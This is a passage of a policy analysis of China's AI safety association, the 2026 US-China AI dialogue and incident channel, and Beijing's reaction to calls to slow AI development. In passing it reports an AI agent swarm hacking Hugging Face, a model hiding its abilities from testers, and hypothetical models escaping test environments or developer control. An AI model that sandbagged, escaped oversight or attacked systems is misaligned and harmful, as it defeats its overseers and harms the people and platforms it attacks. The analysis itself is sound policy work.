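None of the four appears to have suffered much for speaking out. Xi sent Yao his public letter of praise in the same summer as the warning about elimination, and Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance. They have also been careful about whom they criticize, since in the warnings that Singer and colleagues or MIRI quote, none of them criticizes a Chinese company or ministry. They probably risked some influence. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, China's leaders wanted faster adoption of AI, and an adviser who kept bringing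 up extinction could easily have seemed out of touch. But the best evidence of their sincerity is that most of them raised the subject early and kept returning to it, including to Chinese audiences.

### Signs of a display for foreigners

Shortly before CnAISDA's launch, DigiChina's contributors found that its website existed only in English and that many of its links did not work. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that the association still had no Chinese-language website, no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. It also had no role in testing models. The lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that the association did not expect to supervise Chinese developers.

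These facts fit the diplomacy reading quite well, except that a government determined to impress foreigners could easily have paid for a working website and a small office. The lack of both suggests that officials gave the experts permission to represent China and not much else.

The name is a weaker clue. The English version puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese version reverses them. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to emphasize safety abroad and development at home. But the organizers have not used the order consistently. The headline of Tsinghua's English report on the launch puts development first, and *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, does the same. DigiChina points out that balancing development and security is one of Xi's core messages, so including both words in the name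 was a safe choice for any Chinese institution.

The association compares poorly with Britain's institute, which began with about £50 million a year and has employed more than 100 full-time staff. They test models for hacking and biological risks, and study how a developer could make a rigorous case that a model is unlikely to cause catastrophe. The American institute, in the Commerce Department, does similar testing on a much smaller budget. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

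Canada and France are fairer comparisons because they also built networks out of existing organizations, so China's choice of structure is not suspicious in itself. However, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, which shows that a government can give a network its own funding. CnAISDA's founders took catastrophic risk more seriously than some of their counterparts. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control.

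Western governments also had foreign audiences in mind. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at an international summit Britain hosted, and the United States later organized the international network. Unlike the Chinese association, though, both institutes also hired people to test models.

### Sincere experts and a government that wants a seat

Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' concern about frontier AI is authentic, but that the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. They support the conclusion about the experts much better than the one about the government.

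The experts have a long public record of warnings, made in China as well as abroad, including some from before there was anything to gain from them at summits. The main text of the study doesn't quote their interviews, so readers can't tell whether Yao or Xue sounded more or less worried in private. Even so, it is hard to see why a Turing Award winner in his late seventies would invent a fear of extinction and maintain it for years.

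Singer and colleagues write that the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They infer this from CnAISDA's lack of domestic functions and from the leadership's emphasis on economic growth. They cite no internal document and no official who explained why the government agreed to the plan. Their inference is reasonable, but a government that was moderately worried about catastrophe and unwilling to burden its companies might have created the same organization.

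Xue's remarks at the launch are stronger evidence for their view. He said CnAISDA existed to carry out a foreign policy initiative and to talk to its counterparts, even though many in the audience would have welcomed a declaration of alarm from China.

On the other hand, the experts may have been changing their leaders' minds. In April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the CnAISDA group may have been influencing the leadership. But the scientist who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and the university is not a member of the association. Three months later, Zheng told the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop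 beyond what humans can predict and control. If he told the Politburo something similar, that warning came from outside the association's member institutions.

Before the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Singer and colleagues also proposed a test of CnAISDA's influence at home: how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety there, and whether concrete commitments would follow. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang largely repeated his themes from the previous year. CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety, where Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear technology. The experts gained a better platform, but the most specific result was a new version of the companies' voluntary pledge, and Chinese developers came under no new obligation.

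### The American listing of BAAI

In late March 2025, six weeks after the Paris launch, the United States put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts the sale and transfer of American technology to the organizations on it. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that the update covered about 80 organizations. More than 50 were in China, and American officials accused them of seeking advanced know-how for military purposes.

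BAAI protested that it was a private nonprofit, that its research was publicly accessible, and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. The word "private" is hard to reconcile with the government backing that Singer and colleagues describe. The claim about dialogues is true, since *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes BAAI as closely involved in IDAIS. But this doesn't answer the American accusation, because an institute can discuss extinction risk with foreign experts and also do work that is useful to a military.

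Although the listing does not forbid scientists from talking to each other, it mostly makes them nervous, since it isn't clear when a technical conversation becomes a transfer of technology. An American researcher who wanted to show BAAI a new way of testing models would be wise to consult a lawyer first. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) also predicted that the decision would make international work on AI risks harder.

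Reversing BAAI's listing as a goodwill gesture would be difficult. According to the Federal Register (2025), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Graylin reports that Chinese contacts at that year's Shanghai conference most often asked him for removal from American restriction lists, which they saw as an easy way to show good faith.

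CnAISDA lost potential partners in other ways too. The founding director of the American institute resigned soon after Trump took office. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name but keeping many of its functions. The United States had committed $11 million to the international network of institutes, including $3.8 million through a foreign aid agency that the administration largely dismantled.

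CnAISDA kept inviting Americans after Washington put BAAI on the list, though it could have refused to meet them until Washington removed BAAI. This is evidence against the simplest version of the competitive reading, but only modest evidence, because the association exists to hold such meetings.

### The association in 2026

Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that the new world AI organization, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The prediction was about half right. WAICO got a keynote speech from Xi, a treaty and a headquarters, while CnAISDA held a closed evening workshop for just over 70 people at the same Shanghai conference on July 18, 2026, two days after the treaty signing. But CnAISDA still presents itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes, and WAICO has not taken over that work.

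The workshop was more technical than the Paris launch, judging by *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Yao described his team's progress in automated testing of frontier models and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a scale for grading the maturity of an organization's safety work. The guests included members of conference delegations from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore, along with science officials from foreign embassies. They also discussed the proper role of AI safety institutes, a question CnAISDA may not have settled before its launch.

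A closed meeting on testing methods has little propaganda value, which is slight evidence that the organizers' concern is real. However, one co-host, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group, whose job is to explain China to the world. The organizers promised more research on evaluation but mentioned no budget, permanent staff or joint test with a foreign institute.

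Paul Triolo, who also reported from the conference, thinks China is building a distributed system in which CnAISDA is only one part, and that foreigners are mistaken to look for a single Chinese safety institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops ways of testing models, while institutes in Beijing work on which risks to test for and why. CAICT also runs tests, and it invited companies to register for a first round of assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CnAISDA's lack of paid staff therefore does not show that nobody in China tests for dangerous abilities.

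It is less clear how much authority the Shanghai laboratory has. Triolo himself finds little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its results affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging competitors. The British institute also began without legal powers over companies and depended on their cooperation, but it had money, staff and a government that wanted the tests done.

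Graylin left the same conference less hopeful than Triolo. His contacts close to the regulators still used "safety" to mean security and control of information. He found loss of control largely absent from companies' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. The two accounts differ partly because Triolo was describing the people who do the testing, while Graylin was describing the people who could make it compulsory. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which supports Graylin's account, reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

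The experts have continued much of their work outside CnAISDA. In April 2026, Yao joined Bengio and other scientists at the Royal Society in London for the fifth IDAIS meeting. They warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some of the cyberattack methods of national governments within a year, as reported in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The nonprofit Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute organized the meeting, which would very likely have taken place without CnAISDA. The association's main contribution is official standing. An embassy's science officer can more easily justify meeting with an organization that the Chinese government acknowledges supporting than with a group of concerned professors, even when the same people are involved.

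## The US-China AI dialogue of 2026

Chinese and American scientists kept meeting after Geneva, but their governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for more than two years. The government talks resumed in 2026, after an American company built a model that was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The model was Anthropic's Mythos, which became public in April 2026. In May, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. An attacker with the same ability could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that criminals or foreign governments could use AI to launch large-scale attacks on American banks. This concern probably helps explain why the Treasury took the lead in talking to China. Carnegie expected Chinese models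 to catch up soon, so American banks would also have to worry about models that Washington could not control.

Mythos's effect in Beijing is less clear, since Sheehan's contacts disagreed about whether it had shaken officials. The best published evidence is a May 13 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the essay cited Mythos as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI is advancing and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The minister of state security apparently left loss of control out of his own essay four months later, so CICIR was not simply stating the ministry's position. But analysts close to the security services evidently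 saw Mythos as more than a new hacking tool.

Some Chinese specialists had wanted talks before Mythos existed. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue during a visit to Davos, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Bessent called future talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. On May 19, a few days after Bessent announced the dialogue, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it. The ministry's spokesman said that the two countries should promote the development and governance of AI together, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports, but he did not mention non-state actors.

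Bessent's neutral-sounding aim would burden Chinese companies most, because they let anyone download many of their best models. Beijing therefore had a commercial reason to leave that aim out, whether or not it worried about terrorists.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen.

### The September agreement

Relations over AI worsened in the meantime. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. On September 20, Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent then declared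 the dialogue established. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the two sides wanted to reach an understanding on risks including AI agents that escape control.

He Lifeng is far more senior than Yang Tao, the diplomat who led the Chinese side in Geneva, so this dialogue has better access to the leadership than the Geneva talks did. But he and Bessent are also trade negotiators, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treated the AI discussion as part of their trade consultations. That overlap makes it easier for either side to link safety to tariffs or chips. Neither man is a technical expert, and MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July that both governments pair senior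 officials with technical experts.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he told Trump on September 24 that they could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The Russian news agency Sputnik reports that he also asked that the two countries play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, a polite complaint about American technology restrictions. The governments published their results over the next two days. The table compares the official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

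| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

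"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so its use in the American title doesn't mean the dialogue is about machines far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz, but the Chinese government kept using "AI".

The two versions otherwise match almost word for word, unlike the accounts of the Geneva talks. Beijing also told its own public about the dialogue and the channel, which are seventh in Xinhua's Chinese-language list of eight summit outcomes. But neither government mentioned catastrophic risk, loss of control or biological weapons, and neither explained what would count as an incident.

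None of the eight outcomes eased the chip controls, although one extended a wider trade truce. Beijing still agreed to the channel, less than three weeks after the Americans had accused its companies of theft. This is evidence against the view that China withholds cooperation on safety until it gets chips, but it is much weaker because the channel has not yet required China to do anything.

A commentary published on October 1 by China Economic Net, the website of the Economic Daily, gives some idea of how Chinese state media explained the dialogue at home. It said that AI risks such as misinformation, privacy leaks, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse were spreading, and warned that technology and trade barriers would raise costs for everyone. It also suggested that the talks cover how to keep AI systems controllable and handle sudden dangers, but it presented the dialogue as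 mostly about everyday harms and open trade.

### What happened in November

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was more specific than anything in the September agreement. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent.

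The two presidents met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 pledge, which covers only nuclear weapons.

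China's readout doesn't confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against its safety risks and ensure it "always remains under human control". He had said nearly the same thing many times before, and the sentence mentions neither the military nor an agreement. Bessent also first said the commitment covered "any military decisions", then said it covered only major operations. Until Beijing publishes its own version, this is an American account of a conversation and shouldn't count as a Chinese commitment.

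The public record up to early December also does not show whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place or, if experts did meet, who attended. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session, a delegation or an exchange of testing methods. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account either. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the next exchange.

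There is almost as little on record about chips. Ng describes the new restrictions as a source of friction around the meeting. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best one China could buy. He didn't say whether Xi had objected, and Xinhua mentions only a general wish to address each other's trade concerns. Three days after Washington tightened the rules, Beijing still went ahead with the meeting and spoke up for cooperation on AI safety. This is more informative than a complaint from Xi would have been, since a complaint would have been routine. But Xi was hosting the summit and wanted it to go well, so Beijing's conduct is only modest evidence against the competitive reading.

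The United States also showed little urgency to agree on safety. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump said his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

### Who asked whom

The United States took most of the initiative in 2026, as it had in 2023. The Treasury put AI on the agenda of the Beijing summit, Bessent announced the dialogue first, and the United States proposed the notification system. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) complained that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the items.

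As before Geneva, this fits poorly with the idea that Beijing uses safety talks to get American technology. But China also showed less initiative than sincere concern would lead us to expect. Officials who feared that Mythos was a step toward catastrophe would have had good reason to propose a channel themselves.

There are innocent explanations for the delay. The side that asks for a meeting usually has less bargaining power in the talks. Chinese officials had also seen the first dialogue lapse, so they could reasonably wait to see whether Washington was serious this time. The government did take some initiative before the Beijing summit, when China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off". On the whole, Beijing's reluctance to go first makes strong fear among top leaders less likely, but it is little evidence for or against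 moderate worry.

Bessent offers a simpler explanation, that China is willing to talk because America leads. He may be partly right. The country that is behind learns more from a conversation about testing than the country that is ahead, and Mythos demonstrated the American lead very publicly. But the United States was also ahead in 2023, when Beijing received Biden's officials coldly. The American lead also doesn't explain why the United States was the one asking for talks.

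Even if Bessent is right, his claim doesn't establish which reading is correct. An American lead could draw China into talks because China fears what American models might do, wants to stand beside the leader as an equal, or hopes to learn something useful for catching up. The claim also suits the Trump administration because it implies that every measure to extend the American lead also helps safety. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard that could reasonably apply the competitive reading to the United States.

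### What Chinese specialists proposed

Concordia AI collected several Chinese proposals from the week of the Beijing summit. They are much more detailed than anything the government has published about the dialogue, though they are not government policy.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, had the most modest plan. She called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and wanted the two countries to work on narrow problems that clearly threatened both, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. She also worried that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her proposals included exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises, shared definitions and a way to communicate about incidents. She blamed the "AI race" narrative for creating mistrust and giving developers the wrong incentives.

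Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and add practical rules for assessing risks. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses to forbid. The rest of his agenda ranges from agents that escape control and terrorist misuse to employment, climate change and public health. A dialogue that tried to cover all of it would have little time for catastrophic risk.

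Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was the most explicit about conditions, and she set three:

- **Reciprocity:** Both sides would exchange incident reports and testing methods. China would not accept "being folded passively" into technology reviews or compliance rules that the United States had written alone.
- **Limited scope:** The talks would stick to serious dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. AI security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
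- **Openness:** The two powers would not turn AI governance into a closed club, and would include developing countries.

The CICIR essay argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world toward a workable system of AI governance. This claim is hard to reconcile with Cai's third condition, and it flatters Beijing by treating China as the equal of the United States. Readers who favor the diplomacy reading could quote it, along with the essay's warning about loss of control.

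In Concordia AI's summaries, none of these specialists made relief from chip controls a condition for talks. Cai comes closest with her objection to restrictions on cloud services, and the American rule of November 16 on rented chips is the kind of measure she had in mind. But she was asking Washington not to use safety as a pretext, rather than asking for concessions in exchange for China's cooperation. Concordia AI works on AI safety and chose what to summarize, so it may have left out specialists who would bargain harder.

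The proposals also show that not all the requests came from Americans. In May, Xiao and Cai both recommended a way to communicate about AI incidents, four months before Bessent proposed one to He Lifeng. The American nonprofit IAPS was working on a similar idea at about the same time. The Chinese government may have found it easy to accept the American proposal because its own experts had already argued for the idea.

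### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. It proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. The dialogue would help each side do this better. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, while Chinese regulators have spent four years registering and testing models.

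Some of this knowledge is risky to share, because testing for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. Sheehan proposes sharing what adds much more safety than capability. For example, he says Washington should want even its adversaries to use a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He also wants to keep chips out of the talks, and says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only a bargain over export controls. He argues that a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will not do the sustained work they require.

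Sheehan also writes that in a technical discussion, American officials can often tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards against it. They can't simply believe counterparts who say they take the risk "very seriously".

This is a good test because understanding is hard to fake. An official can memorize a sentence about human control, but will have trouble explaining how testers found out that a model was hiding its abilities, or what they did next. In Jervis's terms, the answer is closer to an index than to a signal. A government that had done no such testing would struggle to find people who could discuss it for two days. The Chinese would also learn how much the Trump administration had thought about risks beyond cyberattacks.

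Sheehan treats understanding as useful information about what a government might do, but says it doesn't guarantee that the government will act. How much the conversation reveals also depends on who takes part. Scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably pass easily, but outsiders already know that China has people who understand the risk. The same conversation with officials from the CAC or the planning ministry would reveal more, because these officials can make testing compulsory.

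A Chinese or American official may also know a great deal about AI-driven hacking because his agency uses it, so expertise isn't clear evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. A poor performance is ambiguous too, because a ministry might send the wrong people, as in Geneva, or order the right people to say little in case they reveal how far behind China is.

Finally, the results would be private. Americans in the room might learn a lot about China's motives, but everyone else would depend on what they chose to tell reporters. Such accounts are unreliable, as the conflicting ones from the Geneva talks show.

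### What would make the incident channel costly

As of mid-November, the two governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Agreeing to the channel in that form reveals little about whether a government is concerned about catastrophic risk, because it gives up nothing by letting the other call and could learn something if the other does.

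Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He thinks it needs designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. These would make it usable, which matters in an emergency. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. IAPS' *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* also recommends a light but formal system.

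A usable line would be a costly signal only if it required each country to report its own failures, including embarrassing ones. The rules would need to define in advance which events count, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or giving real help with a biological weapon, and set a reporting deadline of hours or days. They would also need to require enough technical detail for the other side to check the report and protect itself.

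Companies would have to take part, because they usually find out about incidents first. Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the missing element was private-sector involvement. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open models, including Chinese ones. A serious agreement would have required OpenAI to tell the US government quickly, and the US government to tell Beijing. DeepSeek and Chinese officials would have had the same duty if the agents had been DeepSeek's.

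Reporting of this kind would hurt China by revealing weaknesses in Chinese models, embarrassing companies that the government wants to promote, and giving American agencies material for new restrictions. These harms would recur with every incident, which makes them an installment cost in Quek's classification. Beijing would also give something up by keeping the line open during a quarrel over Taiwan or chips, since it has a record of breaking off talks to show displeasure.

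Under any reasonable assumptions, a single honest incident report from Beijing would be stronger evidence of China's motives than the whole September agreement. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives the sincere-concern, diplomacy and competitive readings a probability of one third each. If the chance that China agrees to an empty channel is 0.8 under the first two readings and 0.7 under the third, its agreement changes the probabilities to about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Suppose instead that Beijing promptly reports that a Chinese model has escaped its developers' control, and that the chances of such a report under the three readings are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. The probabilities then become 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07.

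Silence would be harder to interpret. It may mean that there is no serious incident to report, or that a worried government is keeping quiet because it expects Washington to punish the company involved. The two countries could reduce this problem by promising not to base sanctions on reports and by running regular drills with invented incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Drills would build that habit with little burden on either country's AI industry, so a government would have a poor excuse for repeatedly skipping them.

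## Beijing's response to calls to slow AI development

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies asked for a slower pace of AI development. This was more ambitious than a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would not limit how fast either country develops AI. Beijing's reaction is the most direct evidence on whether China talks about AI safety in order to slow the United States down, which is one version of the competitive reading.

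### The claim that Beijing wants to slow its rival

The strongest argument that Beijing's warnings are strategic signaling is that China is behind in AI and short of advanced chips, so it gains whenever the leader slows. Beijing can't make American companies slow down, but American voters, scientists and politicians might. On this view, when Chinese officials warn about catastrophe and hint that they would join an agreement, they help Americans who want a slowdown argue that it would be safe. China could then carry on at full speed, because foreigners can't easily see what its companies are training. Beijing would give up almost nothing by issuing the warnings and could gain the lead in AI.

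Prominent Americans usually make weaker claims than this. On September 8, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. Six days later, Trump said that efforts to make his administration slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by BNN Bloomberg. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

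All three men expect China to benefit if America slows down, but none of their remarks is evidence that Beijing's own safety work is meant to encourage a slowdown. McGuire does argue that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology, but his argument is about chips. Bessent was predicting how China would respond to a proposal that Washington had never publicly made.

If Beijing wants to slow AI development in the United States, we would expect its officials to praise Americans who call for a slowdown, quote their warnings and offer talks on a joint one. A government that feared catastrophe would have reason to do the same, though it should also be willing to slow its own companies. Chinese support for these calls would therefore do little to show which motive Beijing has. If Beijing dismissed them, that would be evidence against the claim that it wants to slow the United States, and weaker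 evidence against the claim that it strongly fears catastrophe.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

The claim also assumes that China would gain from a slowdown, which depends on how far behind it is and on who slows down. The 2026 Stanford AI Index gives the smallest published gap, with the best American models 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese ones in overall performance. Qi cites this figure in the Global Times, along with a JPMorgan analysis that found the summer's open Chinese models had "landed close to the US capability frontier". Estimates in months sound larger. In April, DeepSeek's developers put their V4 model three to six months behind, and McGuire puts the Chinese lag at eight months.

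These figures don't necessarily conflict. A few points on a benchmark can take months to gain, and scores bunch together once a test becomes too easy for the best models. *America First*, a newsletter essay, takes the opposite view to the Global Times and argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model.

There is less dispute about computing power. Thompson describes China as significantly behind in computing and data center construction. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, an account of a panel of Chinese AI leaders, suggests that China's visible gains may hide a deeper American lead in foundational capabilities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and one of the more hopeful panelists, thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years, but said China would first have to make progress in advanced chipmaking.

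A simple calculation shows what an American slowdown might do. Measure the gap in months of progress at today's pace, and express each country's new pace as a fraction of today's. The time China needs to catch up is then:

months to catch up = gap / (Chinese pace − American pace)

If China were eight months behind and American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, China would catch up in 8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 months.

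However, Chinese companies also learn from American ones. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on American work on alignment and security. If an American slowdown left them less to copy and slowed them to three quarters of their current pace, they would take 32 months to catch up. If they could move no faster than the Americans, they would never catch up.

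The table applies the same reasoning to four kinds of slowdown. It covers only the competition between the two countries and leaves out the benefit to both if the extra time prevented a catastrophe.

| Kind of slowdown | Effect on the gap | Who gains competitively |
|---|---|---|
| The United States slows alone | It shrinks, though more slowly if Chinese progress depends on American models | China |
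| Both slow equally, with chip rules unchanged | China stays equally far behind in ability, and needs more time to reach today's American level | The United States at first; China may gain later if it uses the time to improve its chips |
| Both slow equally, with tighter chip controls | It stays the same or grows | The United States |
| Both accept a cap on the largest training runs | It shrinks, because the leader reaches the cap first | China |

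A government that cared only about catching up would welcome some slowdowns and reject others. It should most prefer that Americans slow down alone and ask for nothing in return.

### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he feared that its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that July. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

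His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

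Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting progress, and that a coordinated strategy could give developers time without sacrificing America's lead. He accepted that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reported that he wanted Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He also wanted action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

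Elon Musk and OpenAI head Sam Altman later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

Beijing replied to the essay within two days. When a reporter asked about it, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". The Global Times wrote that the essay looked like a voice of reason but was a Cold War script full of provisions for containing China.

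Some American commentators took this as a refusal of any cooperation on safety. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), an article republished by ChinaTechNews, stated that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. That is accurate for Trump, who wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But Guo condemned confrontation and called for the joint development of AI, which is compatible with either accepting or rejecting a slowdown. He did not say that AI should develop faster or that China would refuse to slow down.

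Sheehan and Zhuang found that editorials in the Global Times and China Daily focused mostly on China and said little about slowing AI development. The editorials accused Amodei of wanting to use export controls to build a lead, then use that lead to design a global safety system without China. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify enormous spending and to win regulations that would shut out competitors. Sheehan and Zhuang think this response was predictable, because the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before it considers any policy proposal made alongside it.

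Amodei's essay is a poor test of whether Beijing wants America to slow down. It combined American restraint, which Beijing might want, with tighter chip controls, which Beijing certainly doesn't want. The essay appeared days after American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models. At around the same time, China's foreign ministry was protesting about an Anthropic report on alleged China-linked activity. Beijing could therefore have answered the essay harshly even if it badly wanted America to slow down or was worried about catastrophic risk.

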